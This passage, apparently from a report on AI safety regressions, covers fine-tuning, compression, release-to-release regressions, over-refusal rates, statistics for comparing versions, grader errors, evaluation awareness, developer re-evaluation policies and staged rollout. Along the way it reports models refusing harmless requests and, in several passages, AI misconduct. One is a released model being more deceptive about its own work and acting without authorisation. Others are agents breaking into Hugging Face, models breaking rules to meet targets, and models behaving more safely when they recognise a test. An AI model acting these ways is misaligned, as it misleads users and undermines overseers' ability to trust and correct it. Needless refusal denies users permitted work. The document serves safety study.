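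*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about unrelated subjects. The model gave such answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so nobody could have predicted it by inspecting the code alone.

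The newer paper also identifies an internal pattern linked to the harmful answers. Blocking that pattern during training cut the share of harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, but blocking it in the weight updates made almost no difference. The successful method resembles a partition, but it contains only a side effect that the researchers already knew about.

### Regressions after harmless training

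Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that harmless training can undo safety behaviour. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 types of harm, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. They then fine-tuned two models, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples, with a public collection of ordinary instructions called Alpaca. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

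The loss was uneven, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently among the weakest areas. Mixing 250 safety examples into the Alpaca training lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 21.8%, but 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%.

Later studies found the same problem in newer models. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers gave two versions of Llama 3 extra safety training until neither complied with any of the test attacks. After fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, one complied with 85.7% of the attacks and the other with 59.6%. Two other skills the researchers had taught the models declined much less, so checking that a model still does its ordinary work is weak evidence that it is still safe.

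Even training a model for a field where safety matters can make it less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) compared two general models with versions trained for medicine, using Japanese conversations about medical ethics. The medical versions scored about 20% and 24% lower on safety.

The size of such losses is hard to measure precisely. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that seemingly inconsequential changes to the training set-up produced surprisingly different safety results. A developer who tests one fine-tuned copy therefore can't assume that the next will behave the same way, even if it was trained in nearly the same way.

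### Regressions after compression

Companies often compress a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, so that it runs on cheaper computers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether companies can skip safety tests if the compressed model still writes well. The study covered 51 combinations of six models and various compression formats. In nine, text quality fell by at most two points or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the combination with the 68-point drop, quality rose by 8 points.

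Seven of the nine came from two popular 4-bit methods, which the study tried in only 11 combinations. With a milder 5-bit format, refusals never changed by more than 2.7 points. All the models were small, so these figures may not apply to the largest ones, but they do show that checking text quality can't replace a safety test.

An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) looked at questions on which three models had shown no bias at full precision. After compression to 3 bits, the models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of those questions.

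### Regressions between releases

A new release may be much more capable than the old one but less safe in some respects. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests whether models break rules to reach a performance target, for instance by altering data. It compares nine older models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios, each with two wordings of the target. Five successors broke the rules less often and four more often.

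Only two of the increases were too large for chance to explain easily. The share of runs with a serious violation rose from 6.3% (5 of 80) with GPT-5.1 to 21.2% (17 of 80) with GPT-5.5, and from 40% with Grok 4.1 to 62.8% with Grok 4.20. The scenarios were artificial and other models graded the results, so these are not failure rates for everyday use.

Developers sometimes report regressions themselves. OpenAI acknowledged "light regressions" for GPT-5.1 Thinking on harassment, hateful language and sexual content. In OpenAI's published scores, the share of acceptable answers fell from 81.5% to 74.7% on harassment but rose from 96.6% to 100% on personal data.

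As with the patient monitor, the result depends on the baseline. Anthropic described its Mythos 5.1 model as slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5.

### Excessive refusal

Developers who find a safety regression may train the model to refuse more, but it can then refuse harmless requests too. After safety training, two models in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) resisted over 90% of harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, for example, might sound harmful. The paper's explanation, which follows from the formula above, is that if the model represents two prompts similarly, training it to refuse one also makes it more likely to refuse the other.

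*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless wording in the training examples. If many harmful examples begin with "Write a step-by-step guide", the model may learn to associate that phrase with refusing.

Newer models sometimes refuse more harmless requests than older ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that one measure of excessive refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama 2 to 8.61% for Llama 3.1, although harmful answers were already very rare. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's own results, reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The newer rate is still low, but the refusals were concentrated in areas such as cybersecurity, where people defending computer systems may need the answers.

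Models can refuse harmless tasks much more often when they work with tools. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an unsafe task in only 4% of cases but refused 17% of harmless tasks. A test suite that contains only harmful prompts would give a perfect score to a model that refuses everything, so it also needs harmless prompts with their own acceptance criterion.

### Comparing two versions prompt by prompt

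The clearest way to look for regressions is to give both versions the same prompts and compare each pair of answers. A negative flip is a case the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined the term for image classifiers and measured negative flips as a share of all test cases. *ELODI* (2022) pointed out that negative flips include mistakes the new version makes with high confidence, so checking only borderline cases isn't enough.

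Suppose developers test an update on 2,000 prompts. The old version fails 40 and the new one fails 30.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old version passes | 1,935 | 25 |
| Old version fails | 35 | 5 |

The update fixed 35 failures but introduced 25 negative flips. McNemar's test, which researchers also use to compare a model's answers in two languages, asks whether such a difference could easily arise by chance. Like the calculation for the patient monitor, it uses only the cases on which the versions disagree, here 60 prompts. If the versions were equally good, each of these would be as likely to be a fix as a flip:

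χ² = (35 − 25)² / (35 + 25) ≈ 1.67

If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five (p ≈ 0.2). The exact version of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two language models, gives about 0.25, so the developers can't claim that the update improved safety.

They could not have learned this from the totals alone. If the update had fixed 10 prompts and broken none, the old version would still fail 40 and the new one 30. But χ² would be 10 and p about 0.002, which is strong evidence of an improvement.

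A result like p = 0.2 doesn't prove that the versions are equally safe either. OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 that regressions in most categories were "not statistically significant", but a small test can easily miss a real regression. The non-inferiority calculation used for the patient monitor is more informative. Applied here, it gives an upper limit of about 0.26 percentage points on the increase in the failure rate, so the update would pass if the largest acceptable increase were 0.5 points.

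Even then, someone has to read the 25 new failures and sort them by type of harm. Suppose the suite covers ten types, and 12 of the new failures concern self-harm, where the update fixed only 2 prompts. The exact test on these 14 prompts gives p ≈ 0.013. With ten types to test, the chance of getting at least one p-value that low by luck is up to 12%, so this result alone doesn't prove a regression. But reading the 12 conversations takes perhaps an hour, and one answer that encourages suicide may be reason enough to stop the release.

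*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight models with 13 sets of training data and found that models with the same overall rate of bad answers can fail in quite different ways, so the type of failure matters as well as the rate.

Developers could do much less testing if they could predict which correct answers an update would turn wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these failures for six pairs of old and new models on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Every new model was better on average, but in one set of programming problems, each failed between 10 and 17 that its predecessor had solved. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions, but other signals often worked better for programming.

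Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one case this repaired 29% of the flips and raised overall accuracy by 1.8 points, but in others it lost about as many correct answers as it gained. The study covered small models and right-or-wrong questions, so it is still unknown whether anyone can predict safety regressions this way. They left changes to system instructions for later work.

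### Answers that vary from run to run

Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt five times on a small Llama model. A single run agreed with the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest word, and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. These figures overstate how reliable a single run is, because that run also counted toward the overall verdict.

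Randomness alone can produce all 25 negative flips in the example. Suppose 280 of the 2,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of failing and the rest never fail. An unchanged model would fail about 28 prompts in each run, but mostly different ones. Comparing two runs would show about 25 apparent fixes and 25 apparent negative flips. McNemar's test still works because chance is equally likely to produce a fix or a negative flip, but these negative flips would not be new failures.

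Developers can tell regressions from chance variation by comparing the baseline with itself, then repeating each prompt whose result changed after the update perhaps 20 times on both versions. A prompt that fails 12 times on the new version and never on the old is a regression, but one that fails twice on each is probably an old weakness.

Repeating tests also reveals failures that a single run misses. In *BLINDSPOT*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 3% of its tests in one run, but 8% over five runs. Testing at temperature 0 reduces the variation but no longer matches how most people use the model, and some variation may remain. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, GPT-5.1 Chat refused the same request in 6 of 20 runs under supposedly deterministic settings.

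### Mistakes by automated graders

People can't read thousands of answers after every update, so developers use other language models to grade them. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 graded answers and found 26 harmful ones that the grader had passed. The paper's other figures imply that the grader missed about 13% of the harmful answers. The paper describes this as missing one violation in ten, but the 26 misses are 9.6% of all 270 answers, including the harmless ones.

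The grader in *SARSteer* (2025) erred in the other direction. Out of 500 answers, it missed 3 harmful ones but flagged 43 safe ones, nearly 14% of all the safe answers. The wrongly flagged answers were typically refusals that explained why the request was dangerous. At that rate, a suite with 1,970 safe answers would produce about 270 false alarms, far more than the 30 real failures.

A paired comparison cancels some grading errors because the same grader judges both versions. But if the new version starts explaining its refusals, a grader that misreads those explanations will report regressions where there are none. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.5's low score on hate speech and found that it came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

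Some graders are much more reliable than others. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three graders, two of them small models, all agreed on only about 22% of labels. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two stronger graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, although that check used only 80 examples.

Checking the first grader's results with a second grader is a useful safeguard. When Kadadekar had a different model regrade 11,470 answers, its grades matched the first model's on about 90% of them and confirmed every dangerous case. In the example above, people could also read all 60 answers on which the versions differ and a random sample of the rest.

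### Test prompts in the training data

A model trained on the test prompts may pass them without being any safer on similar ones. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect on reasoning and mathematics tests. A model that had seen the test questions three times during training scored on average 10.8 percentage points higher than one trained on a similar number of clean examples.

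The problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models a few examples from each of 20 tests, and some wrote out other questions from the same tests, with the answers. The paper proposes recalculating each score with every leaked item marked wrong. Deleting exact copies from the training data isn't enough, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), because paraphrases and discussions of the questions may remain.

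Reusing a safety suite carries the same risk as reusing a medical device's test set. If developers train on the failed prompts, the 35 fixes in the example may just be memorised answers. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent regression set and a fresh set. The permanent set shows whether old failures have returned, and the fresh set shows whether the fixes extend to new prompts.

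The choice of prompts can also distort a comparison, so developers need to test both on prompts that earlier models handled badly and on prompts that resemble real use. OpenAI built one of its main safety suites around cases where its existing models fell short. A new version that was equally unsafe but failed on different prompts would look better on such a suite. OpenAI's tests on realistic prompts avoid this bias but produce very few failures. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers would comply with its harassment policy, so 2,000 such prompts would produce about one failure.

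### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave more safely in a test than in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal signals of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones. If a new version is better at recognising tests, the number of test failures could drop from 40 to 30 even if nothing has improved for users.

The evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), earlier studies linked remarks such as "this looks like a test" with more refusals and inflated safety scores, and altering models' internal signals changed whether they complied with harmful requests. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which behaviour changed by more than 1% in only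 5 of 25 models, and another in which such remarks had little effect.

One remedy is to suppress the model's internal signal that it is being tested. This is hard to do reliably because recognising tests involves at least three traits that are only weakly related, as *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in 37 models. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that the overall share of answers mentioning a test can fall while the part that matters for safety does not. Prompts that closely resemble real conversations are probably a better starting point, but the model may still be able to tell the difference.

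### Filters outside the model

A filter restores some of the traceability that training removes. It is a separate program with a defined input and output, so developers can test it on a fixed set of texts. If they update the model but not the filter, those results still hold.

However, the model supplies the filter's input, just as the pressure routine supplies the trip logic's. Suppose the filter blocked 36 of the old version's 40 bad answers, so 4 reached users. The new version gives only 30 bad answers, but 25 of them are new and may be worded differently. If the filter blocks all 5 old ones and only 15 of the new ones, 10 reach users. The chatbot became worse even though the model improved slightly. Developers can detect this by running the new version's answers through the unchanged filter.

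Filters also differ greatly in quality. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested three moderation tools on 100 harmful answers. Each tool flagged between 17 and 27 of them, while GPT-4 flagged all 100. Current filters can be much stronger. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5 to be extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

A filter works best on harm visible in a single message, such as instructions for a weapon. It works less well on problems that depend on tone or build up over a long conversation, such as the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

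A filter can also hide a regression in the model. If the new version complies with more weapons requests but the filter blocks every answer, users won't notice the weakness, and it becomes a latent fault. It might surface a year later, when the company relaxes the filter after complaints about blocked chemistry homework. Developers therefore need to test the model both with and without the filter.

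## When AI developers repeat safety evaluations and when they rely on old ones

Developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, also test for dangers that a suite of 2,000 prompts can't confirm or rule out, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, available online as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, suggests at least 20 business days for most such evaluations. Less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI was already testing that model's successor. A developer that repeated every evaluation for every version would often still be testing one version when the next was ready, so developers need rules for when they can rely on an old result.

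### What triggers a new evaluation

Anthropic decides when to reassess the risks of its models mainly by the calendar and by large gains in capability. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers some internal models and every model on public release at a date up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier models, but the policy doesn't define "significantly".

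Anthropic can therefore wait until the next risk report to cover an update that is no more capable than its predecessor. If it releases the update the day after a report's cut-off date, the wait could be about seven months. Anthropic may still test the update in the meantime, because it also publishes system cards describing test results when it releases new models.

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on the safeguards that more capable future models will need. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. It can also reopen an assessment if new data emerge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

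OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties in California and the EU, is more specific about updates. OpenAI revises its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's capabilities. When it releases an updated model, it may run lighter tests to find out whether the report needs revising. Some tests have preset threshold scores that suggest a model may have reached a new level of risk. A model that scores below them may need no deeper investigation, while a higher score can lead to work by human experts and outside evaluators.

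The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a risk assessment for the first external release of a frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

The EU code has the broadest set of triggers for reassessment. A developer that signs it must carry out a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and again if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. The code's examples include further training, new tools, new uses, near misses, and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on old results. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It doesn't have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

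| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI's governance framework | EU code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Separate analysis if a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | New assessment if the gain undermines the case for accepting the risks | The same, and also for changes in the model's tendencies, tools or access |
| Compute | None | None | Developers may use training compute to time lighter tests; more compute per answer can require a new assessment |
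| Elapsed time | Risk report every 3–6 months | Six-monthly check whether the report needs an update | Updated report every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions |
| New or changed safeguards | Anthropic reports noteworthy changes, generally in the next risk report | No separate trigger | No separate trigger, but a change counts if it undermines the case for accepting the risks |
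| Incidents | No separate trigger | Serious incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, including those with similar models |

Developers used to rely more on compute to decide when to repeat evaluations. According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, the first version of OpenAI's framework called for evaluations at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for more efficient training methods) doubled. Anthropic's 2024 policy required them after a fourfold increase, or after six months of accumulated improvements following the main training. A model whose effective compute grew sixteenfold would have needed four evaluations under OpenAI's rule and two under Anthropic's. A compute threshold leaves little room for argument about when to re-test, but a new tool or a short training run can change a model's behaviour without bringing it near the threshold.

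The EU code has a requirement that is close to a change impact analysis. The developer must record in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold. At the chemical plant, engineers might write that the valve's closing time is valid only with the present controller. An AI developer might write that its conclusion about hacking is valid only while the model has no internet access. Anyone who later adds a web browser then knows to revisit that conclusion. This method works for changes to tools and access, but much less well for further training, because engineers can't trace its effects.

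### Models judged "similarly safe or safer"

The EU code also has a detailed rule for relying on an earlier model's results. The developer first needs a safe reference model, which must either have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know that model well and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

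A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general capability and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
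- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update. The developer has to justify its claim that the model qualifies in its report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

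The first and third conditions resemble an impact analysis, because they concern what has changed and what harm the change could do. The second is a test of similarity, and its precision depends heavily on the size of the benchmark. Suppose the two models get the same score on a 200-question benchmark but disagree on 40 questions. The standard error of the difference is √40 / 200, or about 3.2 percentage points, so the new model could still be about 6 points better. With 10,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the uncertainty would be less than 1 point. The code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors, but it gives no figure.

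A bigger weakness is that the benchmarks in the second condition measure only what the model *can* do. The third condition covers what the model tends to do, but only differences the developer knows about. A developer that tests capabilities thoroughly but barely tests honesty could truthfully report no known difference in honesty. "No known difference" counts as evidence only if the developer also lists the tests that could have revealed one.

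A reference model that was on the market before the code appeared may never have had the full assessment, so the comparison may show only that the new model is as safe as a model nobody examined to that standard. The definition also doesn't specify whether a model that skipped parts of the assessment can serve as the reference for the next one. If it can, negligible gains could add up over many updates. Medical device makers prevent this kind of drift by also comparing each version with the original.

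If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. In the meantime, users depend on an unverified model, just as they depend on an untested valve when its test is postponed.

### Opus 4.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

In early 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether its Opus 4.6 model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. If it had, the company would have had to argue that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that staff judged the model to be below the threshold, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out a crossing and the judgement was more subjective than they wanted. The company therefore published a report on the risk of the model committing sabotage. It had promised to write one for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding"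 the capabilities of Opus 4.5.

Anthropic admitted that the comparison between Opus 4.6 and its predecessor was uncertain and analysed the risk anyway, which was more cautious than relying on their similarity. Using Opus 4.5 as a fixed baseline also prevents drift. But Anthropic's promise to report depends on capability, so it would not have required a report on a successor that was less honest but no more capable.

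OpenAI found roughly this kind of change in GPT-6.1 Astra, and cancelled the model's release in late September 2026 after internal tests. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was more deceptive, and was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went beyond what users had authorised, continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

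OpenAI would have missed the first regression if it had reused GPT-6 Astra's honesty results, even though a ".1" release sounds like a good candidate for relying on old evidence. Capability benchmarks wouldn't have been designed to find either regression. The EU code would have required OpenAI to consider whether the difference in the model's tendencies increased any of the risks, but only because the tests had revealed that difference.

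The code lets a developer skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed. OpenAI's governance framework requires only that the model's capabilities haven't *materially* changed, but the framework is a public summary of a longer document, which may be stricter. OpenAI also separately commits to updating the report whenever its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold.

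Jain's remarks include no scores or acceptance criterion, so outsiders can't tell how large the regression was or whether OpenAI had decided in advance what would stop a release. Mowshowitz says that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. That would be encouraging if true, because a test that never stops a release gives little assurance.

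OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions, and some old test results might still be useful then. If the base model already knew enough chemistry to be dangerous, its successors probably do too, so the developer can keep the safeguards without proving the danger again. Reusing a reassuring result is usually riskier, because further training could make the model less honest or better at using what it knows.

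### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that these should ideally become safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants such arguments well before deployment because a model can do harm while its developer is still training or testing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

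OpenAI had already slowed its training after that incident, stopping reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on models intended for deployment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company also delayed its largest planned run while smaller runs provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. Using results from small runs to help justify a large one is another way of reusing evidence. It assumes that no important new behaviour appears only at the larger scale. OpenAI says the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability makes it hard for AI safety cases to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

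The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the proposed process would work:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how the training keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, how the developer confines the model, and how it monitors what the model does.
2. Another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
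3. Senior leaders review the case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
5. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect.

The fifth step makes a safety case more than a long test report, because a team that has written down why a run is safe can tell which new facts would undermine that reasoning. For example, if the case depends on the model being unable to reach the internet, the team stops the run when someone finds a way through the network barrier, even if the model hasn't changed. This trigger doesn't depend on how much training has taken place. But the team can link a new fact to the safety case only if it wrote down the assumption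 that the fact disproves. Boeing's four-second reaction time shows how easily an important assumption can go unchallenged.

The dissenting report could help with that, because its author has to look for such assumptions. But the author, like everyone with a veto, would still be an OpenAI employee. Bu reports that internal oversight bodies would have access to the cases, and that auditors would have enough access to verify their contents.

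In November, OpenAI stated that it had introduced safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outside users. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage, and OpenAI evaluates both the model and its safeguards each time. Repeating the evaluation makes sense because the protections change between stages. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once the model has wider access, its own behaviour matters more, so evidence that was enough for one stage may not be enough for the next.

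OpenAI then proposed rules for the whole industry, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary from 1 December. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not say where the first threshold would be or what would count as passing.

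OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests to help judge when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity is easy to compare between companies, but it can miss a collapse in safety behaviour, as in the experiments on compressed working memory. A perplexity threshold may be a reasonable trigger for new tests, but a model that stays below it still needs behavioural tests.

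### How much testing a small update needs

Anthropic's experience is the best argument for testing less often. Its first policy required comprehensive evaluations every three months. Anthropic found that this forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough ones and better methods, so it extended the interval to six months. One round was three days late because staff wanted more time for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do. Rushing this work is dangerous because poor instructions can make a capable model look harmless. Testing less often can therefore improve safety if it makes each evaluation more thorough.

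Delaying an update also causes harm when the update fixes a fault. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 dangerous answers a day to users who discuss self-harm, and a small update would stop this. Four weeks of evaluation would allow 2,800 more such answers. Suppose the update also has a 5% chance of causing a new fault that produces 1,000 bad answers a day for a week before someone notices it. Releasing the update immediately would then add 0.05 × 1,000 × 7, or 350 bad answers on average. On these figures, a quick release with a short test is clearly better.

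The comparison can easily reverse if the new fault might help someone make a weapon, because one answer could do more harm than all the others together, and rolling back the update wouldn't retract that answer. A reasonable compromise is to release such a repair after light testing only if the developer also repeats the tests for the most serious harms. This is close to NASA's rule for safety tests.

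Strict rules also have limited value if companies don't follow them. Discussing the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy as a whole, GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. That is a good reason to drop an unworkable schedule, but a weaker reason to leave a word like "significantly" undefined, since a developer could set a number and openly revise it later.

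The best evidence on the other side comes from OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and restored limited access only after adding safeguards. Repeating every old evaluation would not have been enough, let alone relying on old results. A modification that lets a model do a new kind of work needs new tests, just as a new requirement in the pressure vessel's software does.

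Capability can also rise without further training. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time capability test as a lower bound, because better instructions and supporting software may bring out more later. More computing power can have the same effect. Suppose a model succeeds at breaking into a certain kind of computer in 5% of independent attempts, and the user can tell when it has worked. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If a developer tested the model with one attempt and later makes computing power cheap enough for 50, the old result understates the danger, even though the model's weights haven't changed. The EU code lists more compute per answer as a possible reason for a new assessment.

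Small changes can also add up. Anthropic's rule for separate analyses partly protects against this, because the company compares a new model's capabilities with those of models whose risks it has analysed, not just with those of the last release. But a gradual loss of honesty doesn't trigger a separate analysis of a public model.

The hardest objection to answer is that developers judge their own changes. Under the EU code, outside evaluators normally take part in a full assessment, but not if the developer has found its model similarly safe or safer, even though they are best placed to check that finding. Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, although a trust that oversees the company can ask for a review at other times.

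Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. For small updates, those third parties wouldn't have to repeat every test. They could choose a random sample of the updates that a developer called similar to the previous version, run their own behaviour tests on both versions, and publish how often the developer was wrong.

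## Staged release, monitoring and rollback in cars and chatbots

Neither a developer nor an outside evaluator can test everything people will do with a new version, so many companies use the first days of real use as one more check. In a staged release, they give the update to a small share of users or machines, watch what happens, and decide at each step whether to extend it to more. If something goes wrong, they can roll back the update, returning everyone to the previous version. A staged release is a follow-up check because the first users already depend on the update while the company is still collecting evidence.

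### Decisions to make before the first stage

The company has to choose who gets the update first. Employees and volunteers are easy to reach, but they tend to know the product well and forgive its mistakes. A random 1% of users resembles the other 99% much more closely. The company can also compare the two groups over the same week, when a holiday or news story would affect both equally. With cars, the place matters too, because a month of driving in Phoenix gives little evidence of how the update performs in snow.

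Companies can easily count complaints, software crashes and thumbs-down ratings, but these can miss a dangerous answer that the user likes. To find such answers, someone has to read or grade a sample of conversations.

The company also needs a numerical stopping rule, written down beforehand like any other acceptance criterion, and a person with the authority to apply it.

Rollback is usually fast for a chatbot, because the model runs on servers that the company controls and the old version can stay ready. A car has to download and install the old software, normally while parked, and its owner may have to agree. In either case, rollback only prevents further harm. It also brings back any fault that the update repaired, and it can fail if the old version can't read data that the new one stored. Companies should therefore test rollback before they need it.

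### How many uses it takes to notice a rare harm

Suppose a chatbot causes a certain harm once in 100,000 uses, and an update doubles that rate. In 900,000 uses, the old version would cause 9 harms on average and the new one 18, but the actual numbers vary by chance. If the harms are independent, the chance of exactly *k* harms when the average is *m* is

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

Adding up these chances shows that if the company stops the release at 15 or more harms, it will stop a harmless update 4% of the time and the harmful one 79% of the time. Statisticians often aim for at most 5% false alarms and at least 80% detection, which takes about 900,000 uses here. The number of uses needed depends heavily on how much worse the update is.

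| The harm becomes | Uses needed | Stop at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times as frequent | 30,000 | 2 harms |
| Twice as frequent | 900,000 | 15 harms |
| Half as frequent again | 3 million | 40 harms |

A small first stage with no harm is only weak evidence that the rate hasn't doubled, because the old version has a 90% chance of doing no harm in 10,000 uses and the new one has an 82% chance. The table assumes that the company knows the old rate exactly. If the company has to measure both rates at the same time, it needs nearly two million uses of each version.

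Releasing an update to a few users first limits the harm it does before anyone learns of a problem. In a chatbot with 10 million uses a day, an update would reach 900,000 uses in about two hours if everyone got it at once, and in nine days if 1% of users did. It would have caused about 9 extra harms by then in either case. But if reports take three days to arrive, a full release causes 300 extra harms in that time and a 1% release causes 3. A stage that ends before the first reports come in therefore gives little protection.

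Common faults are much easier to find. If an update breaks one answer in a hundred, a random sample of 300 graded answers will contain at least one failure 95% of the time.

### Waymo and the stopped school bus

Robotaxis seldom meet a school bus that has stopped to let children on or off, so a fault in how they handle one can easily go unnoticed during a staged release. US drivers generally have to stop while the bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

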